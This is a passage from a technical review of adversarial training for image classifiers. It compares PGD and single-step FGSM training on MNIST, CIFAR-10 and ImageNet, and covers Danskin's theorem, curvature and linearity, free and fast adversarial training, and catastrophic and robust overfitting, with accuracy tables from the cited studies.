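PGD climbs to a local maximum of the loss, and there could be a much higher one elsewhere in the ball. To check for one, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points per image until the loss leveled off. For both ordinary and PGD-trained networks, the final losses for each image fell within a narrow range, with no outliers.

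The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90°. On a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

One run of PGD from any starting point therefore gives a good estimate of the highest loss that gradients can find. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist every attack that relies only on gradients. They compared this to cryptography, which aims for security against adversaries with limited computing power. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could still exist. The experiment also left out FGSM-trained networks, whose loss surfaces had caused the original problem.

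In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) tried a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn and maximizes a difference between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss. It reduced the accuracy of the published PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network to 44.5%, compared with 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Their own PGD-trained network had 55.3% accuracy under a strong untargeted attack and 49.8% under this one. PGD can therefore overstate robustness by several points, but this error is small compared with FGSM's.

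### Danskin's theorem and its limits

Training also has to lower the worst-case loss, even though the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Huang and colleagues had shown that, under mild conditions, the developer can hold the worst perturbation fixed while updating the weights as usual. This follows from Danskin's general theorem of 1967.

Each allowed perturbation gives a curve showing how the loss on the perturbed image depends on a weight. The worst-case loss is the upper edge of all these curves. Where a single curve is on top, the edge has the same slope as that curve, so the gradient at the worst perturbation is also the gradient of the worst-case loss.

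A gradient taken at a poor maximizer carries no such assurance. Suppose there are only two perturbations, A and B, and one weight θ, with

loss for A = 2 − θ and loss for B = 1 + θ

At θ = 0, A gives the worst-case loss, which is 2. Training on A raises θ, and raising it by 0.1 lowers the worst-case loss to 1.9. If a weak attack finds B instead, training lowers θ. Lowering it by 0.1 reduces the loss the developer sees from 1 to 0.9 but raises the worst-case loss from 2 to 2.1. If the attack keeps missing A, every update can make the network less robust while the training loss improves.

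*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that the theorem doesn't strictly cover PGD training either, because PGD doesn't solve the inner maximization exactly. ReLU units also make the loss non-differentiable at some points. Mądry and colleagues argued that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so an update computed there at least makes progress against attacks within that region.

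They also stated a corollary that turned out to be wrong. It said that a gradient descent step computed at any exact maximizer lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023) gives a counterexample. The problem arises when several perturbations are equally bad. With two weights, suppose that

loss for A = 1 + θ₁ + 3θ₂ and loss for B = 1 + θ₁ − 3θ₂

At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, both losses are 1. A gradient step on A with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights to −0.01 and −0.03. The loss for A falls to 0.90, but the loss for B rises to 1.08, so the worst-case loss increases. A smaller learning rate makes this increase smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Lowering θ₁ alone would have reduced both losses. The original proof showed that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, but this doesn't imply that moving against the gradient lowers it.

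The 2023 paper's remedy is to look for a direction that works for several adversarial examples at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) likewise says that making a network less sensitive to one adversarial example may make it more sensitive to others. Since PGD finds many separate maxima with almost equal loss, near-ties are probably common. The better argument for multi-step training is therefore the experimental finding that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training.

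### FGSM training and PGD training compared

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide residual network in three ways on CIFAR-10 and tested each version at ε = 8:

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

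The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, which is label leaking. It misclassified almost every PGD image and did slightly worse on them than the network with no adversarial training. The random step that Tramèr and colleagues had used to reveal the ImageNet network's weakness did not reveal this one's, and accuracy was still 95.0%. A developer who tested only with single-step attacks would have chosen the wrong network by a wide margin.

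PGD training reduced accuracy on clean images by about 8 percentage points, but the network classified nearly half the test images correctly under the 20-step attack. On MNIST, at ε = 0.3, a PGD-trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the study, which ran 100 steps from each of 20 random starts.

Transfer attacks gave the same ranking. When Mądry and colleagues trained two FGSM networks from different random weights, seven-step PGD examples made on one reduced the other's accuracy to 0.0%. FGSM training had apparently given both networks the same weaknesses. Two PGD-trained networks shared fewer weaknesses, and examples made on one reduced the other's accuracy only to 64.2%. Against examples made on an ordinary network, a PGD-trained network was 86.0% accurate, close to its accuracy on clean images.

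An independent test soon supported the result. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. PGD training was one of the two exceptions; Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in it, and their attacks left it with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about ε = 8. The other exception, from Na and colleagues, trained on single-step examples plus stored iterative examples from an earlier network. Its accuracy fell to 15% at half that ε.

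### Which ingredients mattered

PGD training differed from earlier methods in several ways at once, and the evidence for each is uneven.

The best-supported explanation is that several gradient steps are harder to misdirect than one. To make FGSM harmless, a network only has to bend its loss along one line from each training image. In PGD, each gradient determines a move of just 2 out of 255, so a misleading gradient does little to weaken the attack, and the next one can correct it. A network could defeat the whole attack only by keeping the loss low, or its slopes misleading, over much of the ball. The developer wants low loss everywhere, and training may well find that more easily than misleading slopes.

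Qin and colleagues tested how many gradients this takes by training the same wide network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. Under their strongest attack, the networks trained with one or two steps had 0.0% accuracy. Four steps raised accuracy to 45.9%, and more steps added almost nothing, with eight reaching 46.0% and sixteen 46.1%.

The evidence for random starts is weaker. Mądry and colleagues argued that because training uses each image many times, a new start each time spreads the examples over the ball, so one start per update is enough. But Tramèr and colleagues had found that training on R+FGSM examples, which add a random start to a single-step attack, didn't make a network robust. On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille began some attacks at the clean image instead of a random point, which hardly changed the result. None of these experiments removed random starts completely from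 multi-step training, so they don't show how much the starts contribute.

PGD training needs a large enough network, but extra capacity doesn't make up for training on a weak attack. The smallest MNIST network Mądry and colleagues tried had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters. It could learn to classify ordinary digits, but with PGD training it predicted the same class for every image. As they repeatedly doubled the network's size, the loss on PGD examples fell. They reasoned that a boundary separating whole ε balls has to be more complicated than one separating single points. On CIFAR-10, a PGD-trained network ten times wider had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, up from 79.4%, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. With FGSM training, networks of both sizes had zero accuracy under the same PGD attack.

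Depth had a larger effect on ImageNet. When Xie and Yuille increased the number of layers from 152 to 338, accuracy under attack rose by 2.4 points. The same change improved an ordinarily trained network's clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. Robustness was still improving at 638 layers.

### When one step is enough

Mądry and colleagues remarked that FGSM is a reasonable attack to train on when ε is small, because the loss is then often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. A second-order approximation shows why:

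loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient at x and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the input. Halving δ halves the linear term but cuts the curvature term to a quarter. Suppose that, for an FGSM step at ε = 8, the linear term predicts a rise of 4 in the loss and curvature cancels all of it. At ε = 4, the linear term predicts a rise of 2 and curvature removes 1. At ε = 2, it predicts a rise of 1 and curvature removes only 0.25, so FGSM achieves three-quarters of the predicted rise.

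This fits the results of Na and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 network, trained on single-step attacks, withstood an iterative attack far better at ε = 2 than at ε = 4. But no value of ε is safe for every network, because H depends on the weights and training can make it larger.

### Why iterative training had failed on ImageNet

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues trained on iterative examples without gaining robustness and suspected they needed much larger models. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, made PGD training work on ImageNet with networks of 101 and 152 layers. Their attacks used 30 steps of size 1 at ε = 16 to push each image toward a randomly chosen wrong class. They started the attacks from random points for four-fifths of the batches and trained only on adversarial images.

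Under a ten-step attack of the same kind, their 101-layer network scored 49.7%, compared with 27.9% for the best earlier defense, a method from Kannan and colleagues that trains a network to give similar outputs on clean and adversarial versions of an image. The 152-layer network scored 52.5%. The paper's title refers to denoising blocks, which smooth the network's internal features, for example by averaging each position with similar ones elsewhere in the image. Adding these blocks raised the score to 55.7%, so most of the improvement over the earlier defense came without them. With the blocks, the network still scored 42.6% after 2,000 attack steps.

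Xie and Yuille then looked for what had made the difference. The damage that mixed batches do to networks with batch normalization turned out to depend heavily on the strength of the training attack. These are the accuracies of their 152-layer networks under a 2,000-step attack at ε = 16:

| PGD steps in training | Adversarial images only | Clean and adversarial images mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% |
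| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 0.0% |

Training with 5-step attacks worked nearly as well as training with 30 steps when the batches held only adversarial images, but it gave no robustness at all with mixed batches. Weak tests could hide this lack of robustness. Xie and Yuille also trained networks with mixed batches and Kannan's method, and those trained on 10 and 30 steps scored 47.3% and 48.8% under a 10-step attack but 3.3% and 23.0% under a 2,000-step attack.

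The clean images were not harmful in themselves. When Xie and Yuille switched to group normalization, which computes statistics separately for each image, training on mixed batches gave 39.0% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack. Accuracy on clean images was 67.5%, compared with 62.3% after training with batch normalization on adversarial images alone. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) confirms that clean and adversarial images have clearly different statistics inside the network.

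Mixed batches are therefore a plausible reason for the failure in 2016, since Kurakin and colleagues used batch normalization and made half of each batch adversarial. But nobody has shown this by rerunning their experiment. Xie and Yuille found that mixed batches did little harm at ε = 8, and the 2016 recipe drew ε at random so that about seven in ten adversarial images had a budget below 8. Kurakin and colleagues also used a different network and an iterative attack with no random start. Any of these differences could have contributed.

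The later success on ImageNet was also narrower than it appears from the headline figures, which were measured with targeted attacks. In a targeted attack, the attacker has to move the image toward one particular class, usually very different from the true one. Qin and colleagues attacked the two published networks without a target, so that any wrong label counted. At ε = 16, the version without denoising blocks scored 6.3% and the version with them 7.5%. Qin and colleagues suspected that this budget is too large, because the altered photographs visibly contained parts of other objects. At ε = 4, a PGD-trained network scored 39.7% under the untargeted attack.

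### Robust networks are closer to linear

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that training on a multi-step attack made the loss much closer to linear around each image. They took ordinary networks for CIFAR-10 and for house-number photographs and trained them a little longer on adversarial examples from the attack. At 100 test images, they estimated the eigenvalues of H, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the image, which measure how sharply the loss bends in different directions. The eigenvalues were much smaller after the extra training. This is the opposite of what the linearity hypothesis suggests, because if networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, successful adversarial training ought to make them less linear.

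The change also shows in the CIFAR-10 network's scores under attack at ε = 4. Before the extra training, it scored 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. Afterwards, it scored 61.0% and 56.9%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted the apparent paradox that a simple attack worked almost as well as a complex one against the more robust network.

Curvature can also make a network vulnerable, as a calculation along one direction shows. If the slope of the loss is s and its upward curvature is ν, a step of length r raises the loss by sr + ½νr². An attacker who has to raise the loss by c therefore needs

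r = (s/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/s²) − 1)

With s = 1 and c = 1, the attacker needs a step of 1 when the loss is almost straight, but only 0.5 when ν = 4. Increasing the slope to 2 in the almost straight case would also reduce the step to 0.5. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this form for images, assuming that the second-order approximation holds.

To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they trained networks without adversarial examples and penalized changes in the gradient between nearby points. Lower curvature alone accounted for most of the benefit of PGD training. At ε = 8, their smaller network scored 36.3% under 20-step PGD, compared with 43.7% for PGD training and zero for ordinary training. A wider network scored 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for PGD training.

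Qin and colleagues measured linearity over the whole ball. Their quantity γ is the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere within the budget:

γ = maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − g·δ |

On CIFAR-10, γ was on the order of 10 after training with one or two PGD steps and on the order of 0.1 with four or more. An error of 10 is very large for cross-entropy, since a loss of 10 means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.00005.

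They then penalized γ directly. Training still needs an inner search, but for the point where the linear approximation is worst instead of where the loss is highest. With two steps per search, this gave 44.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack, while PGD training with two steps gave 0%. On ImageNet at ε = 4, a version that also penalized the slope reached 47.0% with two steps, compared with 39.7% for PGD training with 30. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processor cores. This is good evidence that a few gradients are enough if something keeps the loss close to linear.

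The definition of γ leads to a simple bound on how much any allowed perturbation can change the loss:

|loss(x + δ) − loss(x)| ≤ ε‖g‖₁ + γ

For a linear function, γ is zero and only the first term remains. This term is the sum from 2014, in which many small slopes add up across thousands of pixels. That calculation was right, but it shows that a classifier is vulnerable when its slopes are too steep for its margin. Linearity itself does no harm, and it makes a single gradient a reliable guide to the worst perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explicitly contradicted the 2014 diagnosis on this point. Goodfellow and colleagues had derived FGSM by assuming that networks are nearly linear, and single-step training then failed by making them less linear.

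A robust network can still be very nonlinear over longer distances. Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of the 32 first-layer filters in their robust MNIST network were active, and each had a single nonzero weight. Combined with the ReLU, such a filter outputs zero until a pixel passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, an attacker who brightens a black pixel by 0.3 doesn't change the filter's output. The response is flat around the clean value and bends only farther from it, as Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped a deep network would learn. But when Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

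### Costs and remaining weaknesses

Seven-step training needs eight gradients per update, seven for the attack and one for the weights, while FGSM training needs two. Thirty-step training needs 31. Xie and colleagues trained their 152-layer network for about 52 hours on 128 graphics cards. Taking fewer steps saves time but risks the failure that Qin and colleagues saw with two steps at ε = 8. The risk grows with ε. Even with the linearity penalty, Qin and colleagues took ten steps for ImageNet at ε = 16, compared with two at ε = 4.

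Multi-step training can also go on for too long. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated PGD training on CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy on attacked test images. Accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, and fell to 48.6% by the end. On ImageNet at ε = 4, it fell from 37.3% to an average of 14.5%. The loss on attacked training images kept falling even as test accuracy dropped. They named this robust overfitting. Robustness on the training images gradually stops carrying over to new ones, whereas catastrophic overfitting is a sudden collapse found in single-step training.

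The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Ordinary PGD training then matched TRADES, a later method that balances clean accuracy against robustness, and Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could account for nearly all the recent gains. Other regularizers did no better by themselves. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions that bend less sharply largely prevent the overfitting. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, treat the overfitting as a reason to abandon the min-max form, in which the attacker maximizes exactly the loss that training minimizes.

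PGD training mainly protects against the kind of perturbation it uses. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness to perturbations measured in other ways. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network also kept good accuracy against perturbations with a Euclidean length as large as 4.5. Gradient masking may have made that result look better than it was. The threshold filters give most pixels a gradient of zero, so PGD can't use the gradients to find the pixels worth changing, while a limit on Euclidean length still lets an attacker push a few pixels well past the threshold.

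Multi-step training remains the usual starting point for new defenses. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, adds its method to PGD training, TRADES and another variant. Researchers now compare robust networks mainly with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that needs no tuning, and the public leaderboard RobustBench collects the results. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a robust accuracy of 70.69% for a network from 2023 and 43.21% for a single-step-trained network from 2020. The record in late 2026 was therefore at least 70.69%. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust networks on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and 30 for ImageNet at ε = 4.

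## Single-step training revived with random starts, and its sudden collapse, 2019 to 2020

PGD training gave networks real robustness, but few laboratories had the computing power for its extra gradients. Seven-step training of one wide network on CIFAR-10 took about four days on one graphics card, and training on ImageNet required a cluster. In 2019 and 2020, two groups cut the number of gradients per update to one or two and still obtained robust networks. The second group also recorded what happens when FGSM training fails.

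### Two gradients from one backward pass

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a training method that gets its attack gradients from the same backward passes that update the weights. Backpropagation already computes the weight gradients from the loss back to the first layer, and continuing to the pixels adds very little computation.

One backward pass gives only one attack step, and that step comes too late for the update it belongs to. Shafahi and colleagues therefore trained on the same batch of images m times in a row:

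1. Add the current perturbation δ to the images and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Update the weights.
3. Move every pixel of δ by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and clip it to between −ε and +ε.
4. After m repetitions, go on to the next batch, keeping δ as its starting perturbation.

Dividing the number of passes through the data by m keeps the total number of updates the same. Unlike in PGD, the weights change between attack steps, so each perturbation comes from slightly older versions of the network. Shafahi and colleagues also tested, without any attack, whether repeating batches hurts accuracy on clean images. Even with m = 16, the network was more accurate on them than a PGD-trained one.

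With m = 8, a wide residual network reached 46.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at ε = 8, compared with 45.8% for the published network trained with seven steps. Training took 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 for seven-step training and 780 for ordinary training. With m = 2, robust accuracy was only 33.9%.

On ImageNet at ε = 2, a 50-layer network trained with m = 4 kept 43.4% accuracy under an untargeted 50-step attack. The same attack reduced an ordinary network to 0.05%. Each ImageNet experiment took less than 50 hours on four graphics cards. At ε = 4, two-step PGD training reached 36.4% against 31.9%, but took about three and a half times as long.

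Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses it as a substitute for PGD training, and *SORA* (2026) includes it as a baseline for newer single-step methods.

### FGSM with a random start

Free training takes full-size gradient-sign steps, as FGSM does, yet its networks withstood PGD. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) identified the starting point as the difference that mattered. FGSM computes its gradient at the clean image, while free training computes it at an image that already carries the perturbation from the previous batch. According to *Free adversarial training* (2020), a reviewer of the free method had asked what this carried-over perturbation contributes. Wong and colleagues saw little reason to expect a perturbation made for other images to suit the new ones, so they guessed that any starting point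 other than the clean image would work.

Their method handles each batch as follows:

1. Give every pixel of δ a random value between −ε and +ε, with all values equally likely.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Move every pixel of δ by α = 1.25ε according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip δ to between −ε and +ε.
5. Update the weights on the resulting images.

At ε = 8 (out of 255), the step is 10. If a pixel's gradient is positive, a pixel that starts at −6 moves to +4, and one that starts above −2 stops at the limit of +8. On average, five pixels in eight end at the limit, and the rest end between 2 and 8 away from their original value. Each update needs two gradients, as in ordinary FGSM training.

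Wong and colleagues also adopted two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training. One was a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero, so that training needs far fewer passes through the data. The other was to do much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and tested it with 50 PGD steps from each of ten random starts:

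| Training | Clean images | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation, step 8 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
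| Same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The random start raised robust accuracy from zero to 44% without requiring more gradient computations. Wong and colleagues overstated the result when they called their method as effective as PGD training. Their method matched the 45.8% published for PGD training in 2017, but PGD training with the same speed-ups scored 4.6 points higher than the best single-step network.

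Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, found a larger gap on a wide residual network when they stopped PGD training early. PGD training scored 54.1% and took 998 minutes, random-start FGSM scored 46.4% and took 82 minutes, and free training scored 46.1% and took 359 minutes. The single-step method was therefore still a good choice for anyone who could accept the lower robustness.

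Most of the reduction in training time came from faster training techniques and a different network, not from the single step. To reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues needed 6.3 minutes with random-start FGSM and 17.5 minutes with seven-step PGD. The original PGD code took 4,966 minutes on the same graphics card. The techniques and network account for a factor of nearly 300, and the change from seven attack steps to one accounts for a factor of about three. A single-step pass through the data took a quarter as long as a PGD pass, but FGSM needed 15 passes and PGD needed ten.

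On ImageNet, the method reached about the same robustness as free training in much less time:

| Training | ε | Clean images | PGD, ten restarts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 2 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 2 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.2 |
| Random-start FGSM | 4 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 4 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.2 |

These results are weak evidence that the random start helps, because Wong and colleagues did not report an ImageNet run without it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained both versions. Plain FGSM from the clean image scored 42.1% at ε = 2 and 30.6% at ε = 4, slightly better than the 41.1% and 27.8% they measured with a random start. FGSM training on ImageNet evidently didn't need the random start at these small budgets.

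### Checking the robustness exactly

After the failures of 2016 and 2017, a good score for a single-step defense could easily have been another case of gradient masking. Wong and colleagues therefore checked small MNIST networks with mixed-integer linear programming, which doesn't depend on gradients. A ReLU network is linear once we know which of its units are active, so a solver can treat each unit's state as a variable that is either 0 or 1 and search all the combinations, ruling out many at a time. For each image, it either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none.

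Wong and colleagues trained the networks, which had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units, at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.1, the solver proved that the single-step network classified 96.8% of the digits correctly under every allowed perturbation, compared with 96.7% for the PGD-trained network. Their accuracies under the PGD attack had been 97.5% and 97.7%, respectively, so the attack had missed adversarial examples for only about one digit in a hundred.

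This is strong evidence that random-start FGSM training can produce real robustness, but only for a small network and perturbations a third of the size used in training. At the full size, ε = 0.3, the exact calculation would have taken too long, so the only evidence is accuracy under PGD attack, which was 88.8% for the single-step network and 89.9% for the PGD-trained one.

### Why the 2017 version had been unreliable

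The R+FGSM attack of Tramèr and colleagues also begins with a random step, but training on it had not made networks robust to PGD. It differs from the method of Wong and colleagues in two ways: the random step moves every pixel by exactly ε/2, and the gradient step is only ε/2. (The appendix of the 2020 paper gives the start as plain Gaussian noise. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* has the correct formula, which uses only the sign of that noise.)

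Wong and colleagues tested each change separately on MNIST at ε = 0.3. They trained ten networks per version, each from different random weights, and reported the average robust accuracy and its standard deviation:

| Start | Gradient step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.15 per pixel | 0.15 | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| ±0.15 per pixel | 0.30 | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| Uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
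| Uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

The 2017 recipe's results had a standard deviation of 36 points around an average of 35%, so some networks must have been close to zero and others fairly robust. A single run could therefore have suggested either that the recipe worked or that it didn't. The uniform start made the largest difference, and the longer step helped only in combination with it.

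The one-pixel example from 2017 illustrates what the new start can do. There the loss is 1 + sin(πδ/ε), and FGSM steps right over the bump at δ = ε/2. Now suppose that the random start is −0.4ε. The slope there is positive, so a step of 1.25ε leads to 0.85ε, where the loss is

1 + sin(0.85π) ≈ 1.45

The hidden bump now raises the training loss, so the weight update will push the bump down. This happens for every start between −0.5ε and −0.25ε, which is one start in eight, or about four times per image over 30 passes through the data. But the attack is often weak. A quarter of the starts lie above 0.5ε, where the slope is negative, and end at points where the loss is below 0.3.

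With a step of 2ε, the advantage disappears. Wherever the pixel starts, it ends at −ε or +ε after clipping, where the loss is 1, so the attack misses the bump just as FGSM did. Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network also lost all its robustness when trained with a step of 16, which is 2ε.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues measured the error under both FGSM and PGD throughout training. When they trained with FGSM starting from the clean image, the network became more robust to both attacks for many epochs, or passes through the training data. Then, within a couple of epochs, its accuracy under PGD fell to zero while its accuracy under FGSM kept improving. They called this collapse catastrophic overfitting.

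Andriushchenko and Flammarion published exact figures for a similar run on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Until shortly before epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so the single step was an excellent substitute for the full inner maximization. Around epoch 23, the log changed abruptly:

| Accuracy on test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
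| Under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |

Developers can detect the collapse only by testing the network with a stronger attack. If they log only the training loss and the accuracy on training examples, the collapse looks like a sudden breakthrough. Measuring accuracy on clean images doesn't help either. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the collapsed network classified 85.18% of clean images correctly, more than the 83.81% of the most robust single-step network.

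*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) adds to the definition that the network rarely recovers by itself. After the collapse, PGD succeeds even on the training images, so the word "overfitting" can mislead, since it usually means that a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones. Here the network has overfitted to the attack used in training. This differs from the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found in PGD training, where the network overfits to the images.

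### Detecting the collapse and stopping early

The collapse is easy to detect because it shows on training images. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran PGD with five steps on one training batch of 128 images. If the accuracy suddenly dropped, they stopped training and kept the network from before the drop. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 390 batches, each needing two gradients, so the check's five gradients add less than 1% to the computation. A sample of 128 images gives a rough estimate of robust accuracy, but a fall from 40% to zero is far larger than the sampling error.

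Early stopping preserved robust accuracy of 38.86% for FGSM from the clean image and 40.38% for the random start with a step of 16. Both figures are well below the 46.06% of the best single-step run. Accuracy on clean images was also lower, at about 71% instead of 84%. The likely reason is that the stopped runs ended roughly two-thirds of the way through the cyclic schedule, before the learning rate had fallen to the low values at which a network usually makes its final gains.

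The loss of robust accuracy is larger when ε is larger. At ε = 16, Andriushchenko and Flammarion obtained 22.2% robust accuracy from single-step training with a random start and early stopping, compared with 30.7% from ten-step PGD training. They considered early stopping of limited use because it often greatly reduces clean accuracy.

### Only three perturbation values

Wong and colleagues suggested that the collapse comes from a lack of variety in the training examples. FGSM from the clean image changes a pixel by −ε or +ε, or by 0 if its gradient is zero. R+FGSM combines two moves of ε/2, which either add up to ±ε or cancel. With either method, the network never trains on a pixel changed by, say, ε/3, so it could learn a decision boundary that is safe only at −ε, 0 and ε. They concluded that training examples need to span the whole ε ball, even if each only roughly maximizes the loss.

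As evidence, they attacked a robust and a collapsed network with PGD and plotted how far each pixel had moved. Most of the changes on the robust network were close to the limit, while more of those on the collapsed network fell short of it, at sizes FGSM never produces. This is consistent with a bump between the clean image and the corner of the ball, but it doesn't show what caused the collapse.

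Two of their own successful methods also seem to contradict the explanation. Free training starts with δ = 0 and moves each pixel by exactly ε before clipping, so its perturbations take only the values −ε, 0 and ε, yet it reached 46%. The same is true of FGSM started from the previous batch's perturbation with a step of 8, which reached 42%, so three values are sometimes enough. Computing the gradient away from the clean image can't fully explain these results either, because the run with a step of 16 did that and still collapsed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion soon challenged the explanation with their own experiment.

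### How far the random start helps

Andriushchenko and Flammarion replicated the main CIFAR-10 result. At ε = 8, random-start FGSM training reached 45.1% robust accuracy under PGD and 42.8% under the stronger AutoAttack, averaged over five runs. They also found that, without early stopping, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6 and the random start extended this only to ε = 9. At ε = 10, robust accuracy was zero again.

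Random-start training worked over a narrower range of ε on other data. On photographs of house numbers, it collapsed even at ε = 8. On ImageNet at ε = 6, it collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1% robust accuracy, compared with 20.6% for plain FGSM training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs, so plain FGSM's advantage there may be due to chance. Free training also failed on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16, where its robust accuracy was zero.

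Longer training also brings the collapse back. Li and colleagues ran random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with 25 random seeds, using the stepwise learning rate usual for PGD training. Every run collapsed before epoch 70. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports that the random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. The cyclic schedule of 15 to 30 epochs therefore saved time and usually ended training before the collapse.

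### The same end state as in 2016 and 2017

The collapsed networks closely resemble those from earlier failures, such as the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM. Li and colleagues treat catastrophic overfitting as the same phenomenon as the gradient masking that Tramèr's group had found.

Learning curves from 2020 showed for the first time how the robustness of such a network changed during training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, single-step training taught the network a good deal of robustness, which it then lost within an epoch or two. At least in this setting, the curves contradict the natural conclusion from earlier work that FGSM examples are too weak to teach robustness. Earlier researchers had mostly examined networks after training, when any collapse would already have happened. It is unknown whether the ImageNet network of 2016 collapsed in the same sudden way, because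 Kurakin and colleagues published no curve of its accuracy under iterative attacks. They also trained on mixed batches, with a different single-step attack and varying budgets.

Li and colleagues then measured robust accuracy every ten batches, rather than once per epoch, during the last five epochs of a 30-epoch run that had apparently gone well. Accuracy had dropped sharply there too, but had recovered within a few batches. A check at the end of each epoch would miss such a drop.

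Tramèr and colleagues had seen nothing in the FGSM objective that would lead a network out of the degenerate minimum. A random start can do so, because the gradient at the randomly shifted input sometimes points toward an adversarial example again, and training on that example restores robustness. Li and colleagues suggested that such recoveries become less likely as training goes on, especially once the learning rate is small, until a collapse becomes permanent.

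## Explanations of the sudden collapse, since 2020

### Perturbation length and gradient alignment

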